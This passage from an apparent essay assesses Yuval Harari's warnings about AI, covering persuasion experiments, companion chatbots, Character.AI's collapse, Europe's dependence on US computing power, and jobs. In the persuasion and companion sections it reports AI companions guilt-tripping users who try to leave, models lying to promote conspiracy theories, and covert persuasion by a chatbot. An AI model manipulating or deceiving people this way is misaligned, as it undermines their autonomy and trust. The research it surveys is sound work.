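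Harari is therefore right that feeds exploit emotions and hold people's attention. Over a few weeks, feeds seem to have a real but small effect on opinions. But these experiments could easily miss larger effects, because they change the feed for a few thousand people while everyone else's stays the same. Politicians and journalists learn what spreads and write more of it, which affects even people who have never opened the app.

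### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

A feed can only choose among posts, while a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people who argue for sport or for a living. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they had been talking to. Adjusting for what people thought beforehand, the researchers calculated

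effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement after a chat about something neutral

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points, and AI moved people by 5.9 points more.

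In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an April 2026 paper, also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

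AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed version, predicted the effect very well. But the researchers had told the AI to rely on information, so they did not test how well it could persuade people by appealing to their emotions.

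Research on conspiracy theories supports the same conclusion. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of an AI meant to talk believers out of a theory. The version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse than the rest. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade anyone, still reduced belief by about 12 points. On this evidence, AI changes minds mainly by giving people reasons, so "hacking" is a poor word for what it does.

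Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when the AI was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it. Instructing them to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that even accurate claims can mislead by omission.

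People may also lower their guard with a machine. For *From People to Prompts* (2026), Tomaino and his colleagues had an AI argue against participants' views on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants they were chatting with an AI and others that it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and so gave way more. This could also do some good. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more willing to consider the other side, and less hostile towards it, when they believed the message came from AI.

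Elections are a harder test because voters already have firm opinions about the candidates. Before the American election of 2024, researchers had more than 2,000 people talk to a chatbot for about six minutes. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, around four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by more than two points, and that the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. In two experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

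The effects fade, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants had agreed to have a conversation about a topic someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to what Harari fears. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

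Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On the researchers' finer scale, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, about a tenfold difference. They concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have a political argument.

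The comparison counts against the idea that AI can easily hack people. A hack should work best when the victim doesn't notice it, but here the visible method worked far better. The most likely reason is that economic policy seldom comes up when someone wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, so the hidden chatbot had few chances to argue. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, likewise reports that models shifted opinions when instructed to argue for one side, but had no detectable effect when people used them only for information.

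Even a small effect could decide a very close election. Suppose 40% of voters use a chatbot that quietly favours one candidate, and it persuades 1% of them to switch to that candidate from the other. Each candidate's share would change by 0.4 points, and the gap between them by 0.8. This example assumes that votes shift as easily as opinions about economic policy, when most voters hold on to a candidate more firmly. But a company that controls a popular model could try this in every election at almost no cost, and outsiders might not notice.

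### Are people still free to choose?

In *The myth of freedom* (2018), an essay for The Guardian, Harari argued that people have a will but that it isn't free, since nobody chooses their own desires. This complicates his warning, because if people never had free will, an algorithm cannot take it from them. He needs to explain what they are losing.

Many philosophers would answer that freedom does not require choices without causes. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wishes not to want a cigarette, but gives in to the craving, is unfree. On this view, people are free when they act on a desire they accept after reflection, wherever it came from. A friend who recommends a novel influences what someone reads without taking away the choice. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But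 don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most influence does not threaten freedom, because it does not bypass a person's judgement.

By Frankfurt's standard, Harari has a good case about how people spend their time. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated from an experiment with about 2,000 people that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. People spent that time scrolling when, by their own standards, they would rather have stopped. Harari's case about opinions is weaker. Someone who changes their mind after reading 37 claims has used their judgement, though on bad material if half of the claims are false.

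Frankfurt's view is weak on a point that helps Harari, because a skillful enough influence could also change what people approve of when they reflect, and they would still count as free. Adults bring values to an AI that they formed elsewhere, but a child who talks mostly to an AI might form them in those conversations. Harari's claim about free will is too sweeping for adults on social media, but it raises a serious question about children that no experiment has lasted long enough to answer.

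### Does whoever masters language control society?

Harari is right that AI can use language well enough to pass as human. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had participants chat with a person and a machine at once for five minutes, then say which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted they had secretly posted more than a thousand AI comments, some under invented identities, in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them.

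AI-written text is also spreading quickly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had written or heavily edited about 24% of the text in corporate press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases. Harari predicted in Davos that most of the words in people's minds would soon come from a machine. Yakura and colleagues found an early sign of this in recordings of academic talks and podcasts, where speakers used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT appeared.

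Fluency doesn't give a speaker authority, however. When a judge sentences someone to prison, the ruling takes effect because the law gives judges that power and the police enforce it. An AI could write a better judgment, but it would have no legal force. The same is true of Harari's favourite example, religions that grant supreme authority to a text. A rabbi's rulings count because a community accepts that rabbi. Harari asked in Davos what happens to Judaism once the greatest expert on its books is an AI, but believers could go on choosing a less learned human.

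Communities might decide to accept an AI. Harari told Minton Beddoes that trust is moving from people to algorithms, and gave the examples of cryptocurrency and of readers who distrust journalists but take their news from a feed. So his argument from language depends on what people choose to trust. Mastery of language makes AI a strong candidate for that trust but doesn't guarantee it. Even a very persuasive AI has to keep people listening, which is far easier for a companion than for a campaigner.

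### How many people have AI companions?

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for companionship depend on what counts as a companion. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by the American charity Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. The Pew Research Center asked a narrower question for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), and 12% of American teenagers said they got emotional support or advice from chatbots.

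About a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But companionship is a small part of what people do with general chatbots. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection.

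Even if only a small percentage of users become attached to a chatbot, that can be a very large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which was not designed as a companion. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, and some users said they had lost a friend. So many protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

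### Do companions make people lonelier?

Harari said in Karlín that young people's relationships with AI shape what they expect from other people. The sociologist Sherry Turkle similarly says in Hayes's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026) that people begin to judge human interactions by what a chatbot can deliver. A chatbot is available at any hour and has no problems of its own. It's plausible that friends will seem disappointing by comparison, but the harms of new media have often turned out to be smaller than people feared.

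AI companions seem to help over a few minutes or days. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Much of the benefit came from feeling heard. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This evidence is weak because the students had chosen the app and reported its effects themselves, but it would be wrong to ignore it.

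A chatbot designed as treatment has done even better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues reported testing one called Therabot with 210 adults. Among people with depression who used it for four weeks, symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than among those on a waiting list. Clinicians had spent years developing Therabot and monitored its conversations during the trial, which companies that sell companion chatbots do not usually do.

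In a longer study of ordinary chatbots, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text or voice and to discuss personal or impersonal topics, and these differences had mixed and mostly small effects. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

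The best test so far is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In trials with 3,532 people, they altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version, perhaps because the extreme version seemed false. After a month, users showed signs of still wanting the AI, although it had brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social wellbeing.

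Kirk and colleagues also found that a month of contact changed what people believed about AI consciousness. Harari told Minton Beddoes in August 2026 that he expected close relationships to have this effect. The finding is also relevant to his worry that AI might join the debate about its own rights, since people will find it harder to restrict something they think can suffer.

Companion apps come closest to hacking in Harari's sense when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot tried to keep the user by, for example, making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This is manipulation by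 both Simon's and Harari's definitions, though its purpose was to keep customers a few minutes longer, not to win votes.

### What happened to Character.AI?

Character.AI shows what can go wrong when a company sells intimacy to young people. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and it let users talk to invented characters, including romantic partners. It attracted about 20 million monthly users, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion.

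In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

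On 12 October 2026, the day before Harari spoke at Forum 2000, Character.AI declared bankruptcy, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, October 2026). Its users' conversations were among its most valuable assets. *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, November 2026) describes the objections to selling them.

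In early December a buyer won Character.AI at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. The service will keep running, and the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, December 2026).

The case partly supports Harari. Millions of people did grow close to the company's AI companions, and in their lawsuits the families describe the harm he warned of. But nobody accused the company of using that closeness for politics. The sale also points to a danger he has said less about. Users told their companions things they may never have told anyone else, and they could not choose who would own those records next. A buyer with political aims would get both the records and a character that users already trust.

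### How much of this threatens democracy?

If AI is so persuasive, its effects should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them outside experiments and found no evidence of any. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some political campaigns experimented with AI that texts with voters, mostly to hear from more of them and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But few people will give a campaign's chatbot the 14 minutes that Hackenburg's participants typically spent.

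One defence is to make models refuse to lie, which Costello and colleagues showed developers can do. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little education about AI also helps. Rival campaigns can use the same models, so some of their effects will cancel out, but any bias that the maker has put into the model will remain. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

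Harari's claim about intimacy has the best support of the three. Millions of people are attached to AI, and the strongest trial found that this attachment can grow without making them better off. There is strong evidence that AI can "hack" people in the sense of holding their attention, but only weak evidence that it can control their opinions. His claim about language is partly right, because AI can imitate a citizen in conversation but has not acquired the authority that makes laws and institutions work.

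Harari's fear for democracy depends on a link between intimacy and persuasion that nobody has properly tested. Hackenburg's persuaders had no prior relationship with the people they talked to, and the chatbot in the eight-week experiment was an assistant, not a companion. A companion has an advantage over both because its users choose to come back every day and are happy to talk about themselves. It might be much more persuasive, or users might resent it as soon as it brought up politics. To find out, researchers would have to let people grow fond of an AI for months and then have it recommend a candidate, which an ethics committee would have good reason to forbid.

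## What would happen to jobs and to small countries such as Czechia?

Harari expects AI to make a few countries richer and leave most others poorer and dependent on them. Czechia already depends on American companies, which own most of the computing power that AI needs, and it could not replace that computing power alone. There is much less evidence for his prediction about jobs. Some young workers and call-centre staff have probably lost their jobs to AI, but no study has found the collapse in professional work that he expects. In his example of a Prague lawyer, Czechia could end up richer or poorer, depending on what the foreign AI costs and what the lawyer does next.

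### Empires and vassals

In Karlín, Harari said that the world was entering an age of "AI empires", according to Impuls. He meant the United States and China, which are concentrating enormous economic and military power. He argued that AI differs from earlier sources of imperial power because a few centres can control the world's data and computing. An empire that wanted more wheat had to hold land and leave farmers on it, whereas data can travel by cable to a data centre on another continent.

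Harari thought joining forces with the rest of the EU was the best of the three options he gave Czechia. In an August interview in Mladina, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he gave Europe as a whole only two options. It could become a vassal of the United States and hope the Americans would share some of their wealth, or it could spend billions on its own AI. He said it was not too late to do the latter, but little time was left.

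He thinks this dependence would be worse than earlier kinds. Countries that bought machine guns from Britain in the nineteenth century could keep firing them after a quarrel, because Britain had no way to switch them off. If Europeans did something the Americans disliked, he said, the Americans could paralyse Europe's weapons, infrastructure and government offices.

### Where is the computing power?

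Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power was in the United States in May 2025 and 15% was in China, while Germany, France and Japan had only marginal shares. The estimate covers only the large clusters of AI chips that Epoch could identify, which are a minority of those in the world. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the EU's share below 5%, but it relies partly on Epoch's data, so it is not independent confirmation.

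These figures show where the machines are, but American companies own many of those in Europe. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites Oxford research which found that only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A Czech hospital could therefore keep its data in Frankfurt and still depend on an American company to run the data centre.

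Development of the leading models is even more concentrated. According to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database. Europe has serious AI companies, such as Mistral in France, but none has a model as capable as the best American ones.

The gap in spending suggests this will not change soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2% of the country's economic output. The EU's main programme for large AI data centres is worth about $34 billion over several years, which the American companies would spend in about 19 days.

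### What are Europe and Czechia building?

An EU *AI factory* is a supercomputer for AI together with advisers who help companies and researchers use it. Europe has 19. An *AI gigafactory* would be far larger. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU invited companies on 30 July 2026 to bid to build up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

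Most of the money is still uncertain. Of the announced €30 billion, €20 billion is expected to come from private investors, and the EU had firmly committed only about €1 billion. Sedlák writes in *Sliby vs. realita* that the European Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion itself, but the plan now has €10 billion of public money, including contributions from national budgets.

The organisers have also postponed the bidding deadline from 12 November to 3 December, and then to 4 February 2027 for one of the two groups of bids. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed more time to approve their budgets. Such delays are a weakness of the option Harari prefers, because countries that act together must wait for one another.

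The winners should start operating within 18 months of being selected, so the first gigafactory is unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. By then it may no longer look large, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, the record would grow about elevenfold in two more years.

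České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecommunications company, wants to build one of the seven on the edge of Prague. The project would cost about CZK 100 billion, with 70 billion from the company and 15 billion each from the Czech state and the European Commission, according to Radio Prague International's *Government approves infrastructure project for AI Gigafactory* (2026). The state's initial commitment is only CZK 2.5 billion between 2028 and 2032, which the EU would match, according to InternetUA's *Велика ставка на ШІ. Прага залучить 4 млрд євро у будівництво AI-гігафабрики* (2026).

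Czechia has firmer plans for a much smaller machine. The supercomputer centre IT4Innovations in Ostrava will buy KarolAIna, a computer with about 340 AI chips, according to Brno University of Technology. It will cost €11.25 million to buy and €8.75 million to run for five years. The Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) notes that suitable chips are scarce and take a long time to arrive.

One can roughly check Harari's claim that a Czech AI would be "almost impossible". The time it takes to train a model is

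time = operations needed ÷ (operations per second × share of capacity in use)

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. KarolAIna should perform 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Assuming training used 40% of that capacity, 10²⁶ operations would take KarolAIna more than nine years. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the same kind would take less than 12 days.

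Harari is therefore right about Czechia on its own, and right that a joint European effort could work. But the 12 days cover only the final training run. A developer also needs computing power to run thousands of experiments and serve customers, and researchers who know methods that the American companies keep secret. Europe would need longer to acquire that knowledge than to be able to afford the machines.

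Czechia gets more for its money by sharing a supercomputer. It is paying €7.37 million, about 2% of the €387.8 million contract, towards LUMI-AI, a European supercomputer in Finland, according to Týden.cz's *Čeští vědci a firmy budou mít přístup k jednomu z nejvýkonnějších AI* (2026). Czech researchers and companies will have access to the machine, one of Europe's most powerful for AI, when it opens in the second half of 2027.

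Europe would still depend on American chips. According to Sedlák's *Obří české AI datacentrum bude používat servery vyrobené v Pardubicích*, the servers for the Czech gigafactory could come from a Foxconn plant in Pardubice and run software written in Prague and Brno, but their AI chips would be Nvidia's. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three chip suppliers for the gigafactories, all of them American.

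### Could the Americans switch Europe off?

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It exempted 18 allies, including Germany and France, but not Czechia, even though Czechia is in NATO. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main limits took effect. The episode supports Harari's advice to act through the EU, since the US government was willing to treat EU members differently from one another.

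In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. This was a small example of the kind of remote shutdown that Queen Victoria could not order. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. Paralysing a whole country's government would be a far more hostile act and would ruin the American companies' business in Europe, but the threat can work even if nobody carries it out.

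Open-weight models weaken the threat. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can download a copy, and nobody can switch that copy off from abroad. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, the model led the open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026).

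The best open-weight models are some months behind the best American ones. This gap hardly matters for most uses in a small country. A tax office that lost access to its American AI could go back to work with an open-weight model as good as the one it had used some months earlier. The gap matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker with the newest model may find a weakness that the defender's older model misses.

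These models are an imperfect way to escape dependence. The strongest are Chinese, and their makers can stop publishing them. Alibaba withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Running a large model for a whole country also takes many chips. Charles University in Prague coordinates OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for all the EU's official languages, but its budget of about €37 million is tiny compared with those of the leading companies.

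Europe also has leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany supplies their mirrors. Without these machines, manufacturers could not build new factories for Nvidia's best chips. Czechia has a smaller part in the industry. Factories in Brno make a large share of the world's electron microscopes, which chipmakers use to look for defects, but an American company owns the biggest of those factories.

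This leverage is harder to use than the power to cut off cloud services. If ASML stopped deliveries, existing factories would go on producing chips for a long time, while a cloud company can close an account in minutes. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and the Dutch government has so far restricted exports to China largely at American request. Europe could make a long conflict very expensive for the United States, but it might suffer badly in the first week. "Vassal" is too strong a word for Europe as a whole, though it may fit a small country that has to bargain alone.

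### The lawyer in Prague

In the talk that K-News summarises, Harari asked why a Prague company should keep its local lawyer, who cannot remember all Czech and EU law, charges a lot, and does not answer an email sent at eight in the evening until the next day. An AI lawyer from Texas would know all of that law, answer at once and cost several times less. He thought the United States might enjoy a short boom and even gain new occupations, but he expected taxi drivers, accountants and financial analysts in most other countries to lose their work as well.

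Suppose the company pays its lawyer CZK 1,000,000 a year and the Texan service costs CZK 200,000. These figures, like those in the table below, are invented. It looks as if Czechia has lost the lawyer's million, but the company has kept 800,000 of it and only 200,000 has gone to Texas. If *F* is the old fee, *P* is the price of the AI and *W* is what the lawyer earns in a new job, then

change in Czech income = (*F* − *P*) − (*F* − *W*) = *W* − *P*

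The first bracket is the company's gain and the second is the lawyer's loss. The old fee cancels out, so Czechia as a whole gains if the lawyer's new job pays more than the AI costs, even if it pays much less than the old one.

| Price of the AI (CZK) | Lawyer's new income (CZK) | Change in Czech income (CZK) | Tax collected, from 350,000 before (CZK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 600,000 | +400,000 | 378,000 |
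| 200,000 | 0 | −200,000 | 168,000 |
| 900,000 | 600,000 | −300,000 | 231,000 |

The last column assumes that the lawyer pays 35% of any income in tax and social insurance and that the company pays the Czech corporate rate of 21% on what it saves. In the first row, the lawyer loses 40% of a good income, while nearly everyone else does well. In the second row, the state collects less than half as much as before and has an unemployed lawyer to support. Harari made a similar point to Mladina, saying that without a tax base Europe could not keep even its present social systems.

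Only the third row fits the word "vassal". If one foreign company controls the only good AI lawyer, it can charge slightly less than a human lawyer and keep almost the whole saving. Competition and open-weight models prevent this. If the Texan price rose to 900,000, a company in Brno could offer a slightly older model for 300,000, and most of the income would stay in Czechia.

The example also assumes that the Prague company has Czech owners. Many of the largest companies in Czechia have foreign owners, who could take the savings as dividends. Most of the million would then leave the country even if the AI were free.

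Czech law also protects the lawyer for now, because it largely reserves the regular sale of legal services to members of the bar and a few other professions. The Texan service could not appear in a Czech court. But a company can still have an AI draft its contracts and pay a lawyer for an hour to check them, which would save nearly as much.

### Why a basic income stops at the border

Technology executives often suggest a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as an answer to mass unemployment. According to K-News's summary, Harari replied that such proposals always mean payments inside rich countries, and that no government in Washington would send monthly cheques to dismissed textile workers in Bangladesh or unemployed lawyers in Czechia. He told Mladina that government stakes in AI companies would not help either, because the American government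 would spend the proceeds on Americans.

Czechia has about nine million adults. Paying each of them CZK 15,000 a month would cost around CZK 1.6 trillion a year, or roughly two-thirds of current state spending. A government could cover part of that by cutting other benefits, but it could hardly do so while AI was also reducing its tax revenue.

Money does sometimes cross borders through the EU budget, from which Czechia has received much more than it has paid in since it joined in 2004. But the EU's richer members pay for this from their own tax revenue, which would also shrink if the profits from AI went to California. A country can also gain from foreign companies' profits by owning shares in them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, including the American technology giants, and Czech pension funds could do the same on a smaller scale. Bangladesh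 has far less to invest, so Harari's point applies most strongly to the countries that would most need the money.

### Has AI destroyed jobs yet?

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) reports that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the call-centre workers who left for another job went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

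The Philippines, one of the world's main call-centre countries, seems to be an exception. Its industry association says that contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). The association benefits from reporting growth, and its figure covers more than call centres. Both figures may still be right, because companies under pressure to save money can replace some American staff with chatbots and move other jobs to Manila. In that case, AI caused only part of the decline in rich countries.

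The best evidence that AI has already reduced hiring comes from young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

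Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting. The three researchers allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company, and the decline remained. They also found that the decline was mainly in work where AI does a task for someone, and much smaller where it helps a person do it. This makes AI a likely cause, though companies may only have expected it to replace beginners.

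In Denmark, a country closer to Czechia in size and institutions, Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users said AI saved them about 3% of their time. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence about the next ten years.

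In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic legal tasks, some with AI and some without. AI increased productivity on most tasks, with gains ranging from about a third to more than 100%, and often improved the quality too. Yet American law graduates of 2024 found work at a record rate. Cheaper legal help may attract clients who used to do without it, which would protect lawyers' jobs until AI no longer needs a lawyer to check its work.

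Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). AI can't explain the whole decline, because labour's share was falling for decades before chatbots. Economists also blame cheap imports, weak unions and the growth of a few dominant companies.

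The AI boom can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. If Nvidia earns another $100 billion in profit from selling chips, total income rises and workers' share of it falls, even though every worker keeps the same job and wage. Productivity would be a better sign of mass replacement, because it would rise sharply if companies produced as much with far fewer people. American output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year before, which *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) describes as the low end of the past two years' range.

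Harari also makes an argument that doesn't depend on data about the past. According to Mladina, he said that the huge investments in AI can pay off only if it takes over all kinds of work, from a textile worker's in Bangladesh to a lawyer's in London. This is a good reason to think that companies will try to make that happen, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. In the talk K-News summarised, Harari himself allowed for failure, saying that AI only slightly cleverer than people would disappoint investors and cause an enormous crash. A crash would also hurt Czechia, but it would not make the country's lawyers obsolete.

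### Could AI help poorer countries catch up?

The main argument against Harari's picture of ever wider gaps is that AI makes expertise available at nearly the same low price everywhere, and expertise is what poorer countries lack most. A village without a doctor gains more from a competent medical chatbot than a city full of specialists does. Similarly, a small Czech manufacturer that could never afford a German lawyer can now use AI to check a German contract in minutes, which is the reverse of Harari's Prague example.

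Several experiments support this. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, studied 5,172 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved by about twice as much. The assistant had been trained on the best agents' conversations, so beginners were in effect learning from them.

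*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study conducted with OpenAI and Penda Health, analysed 39,849 patient visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. An AI checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. The system helped the clinics treat patients better without replacing their staff.

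Cheap AI advice does not help everyone equally, though. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked about harder problems and may have been less able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If the same is true of countries, AI could help Czechia catch up with Germany while Bangladesh falls further behind both.

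## What does Harari want governments to do, and would it work?

Harari's proposals are more modest than his warning. He wants governments to stop AI from posing as people and forming harmful relationships, and to decide whether AI can become a legal person. He also wants companies to give up the race to superintelligence. By December 2026 the EU, China and several American states had passed laws on AI posing as people, AI companions or legal personhood. No government had agreed to halt the race, although his fear of losing control depends mostly on the race.

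### What he has proposed

The freely available part of Ehl's report from Forum 2000 contains no proposals, so all of these come from Harari's other appearances.

- Governments should forbid AI to pose as a human being, as he said in Karlín, according to Impuls.
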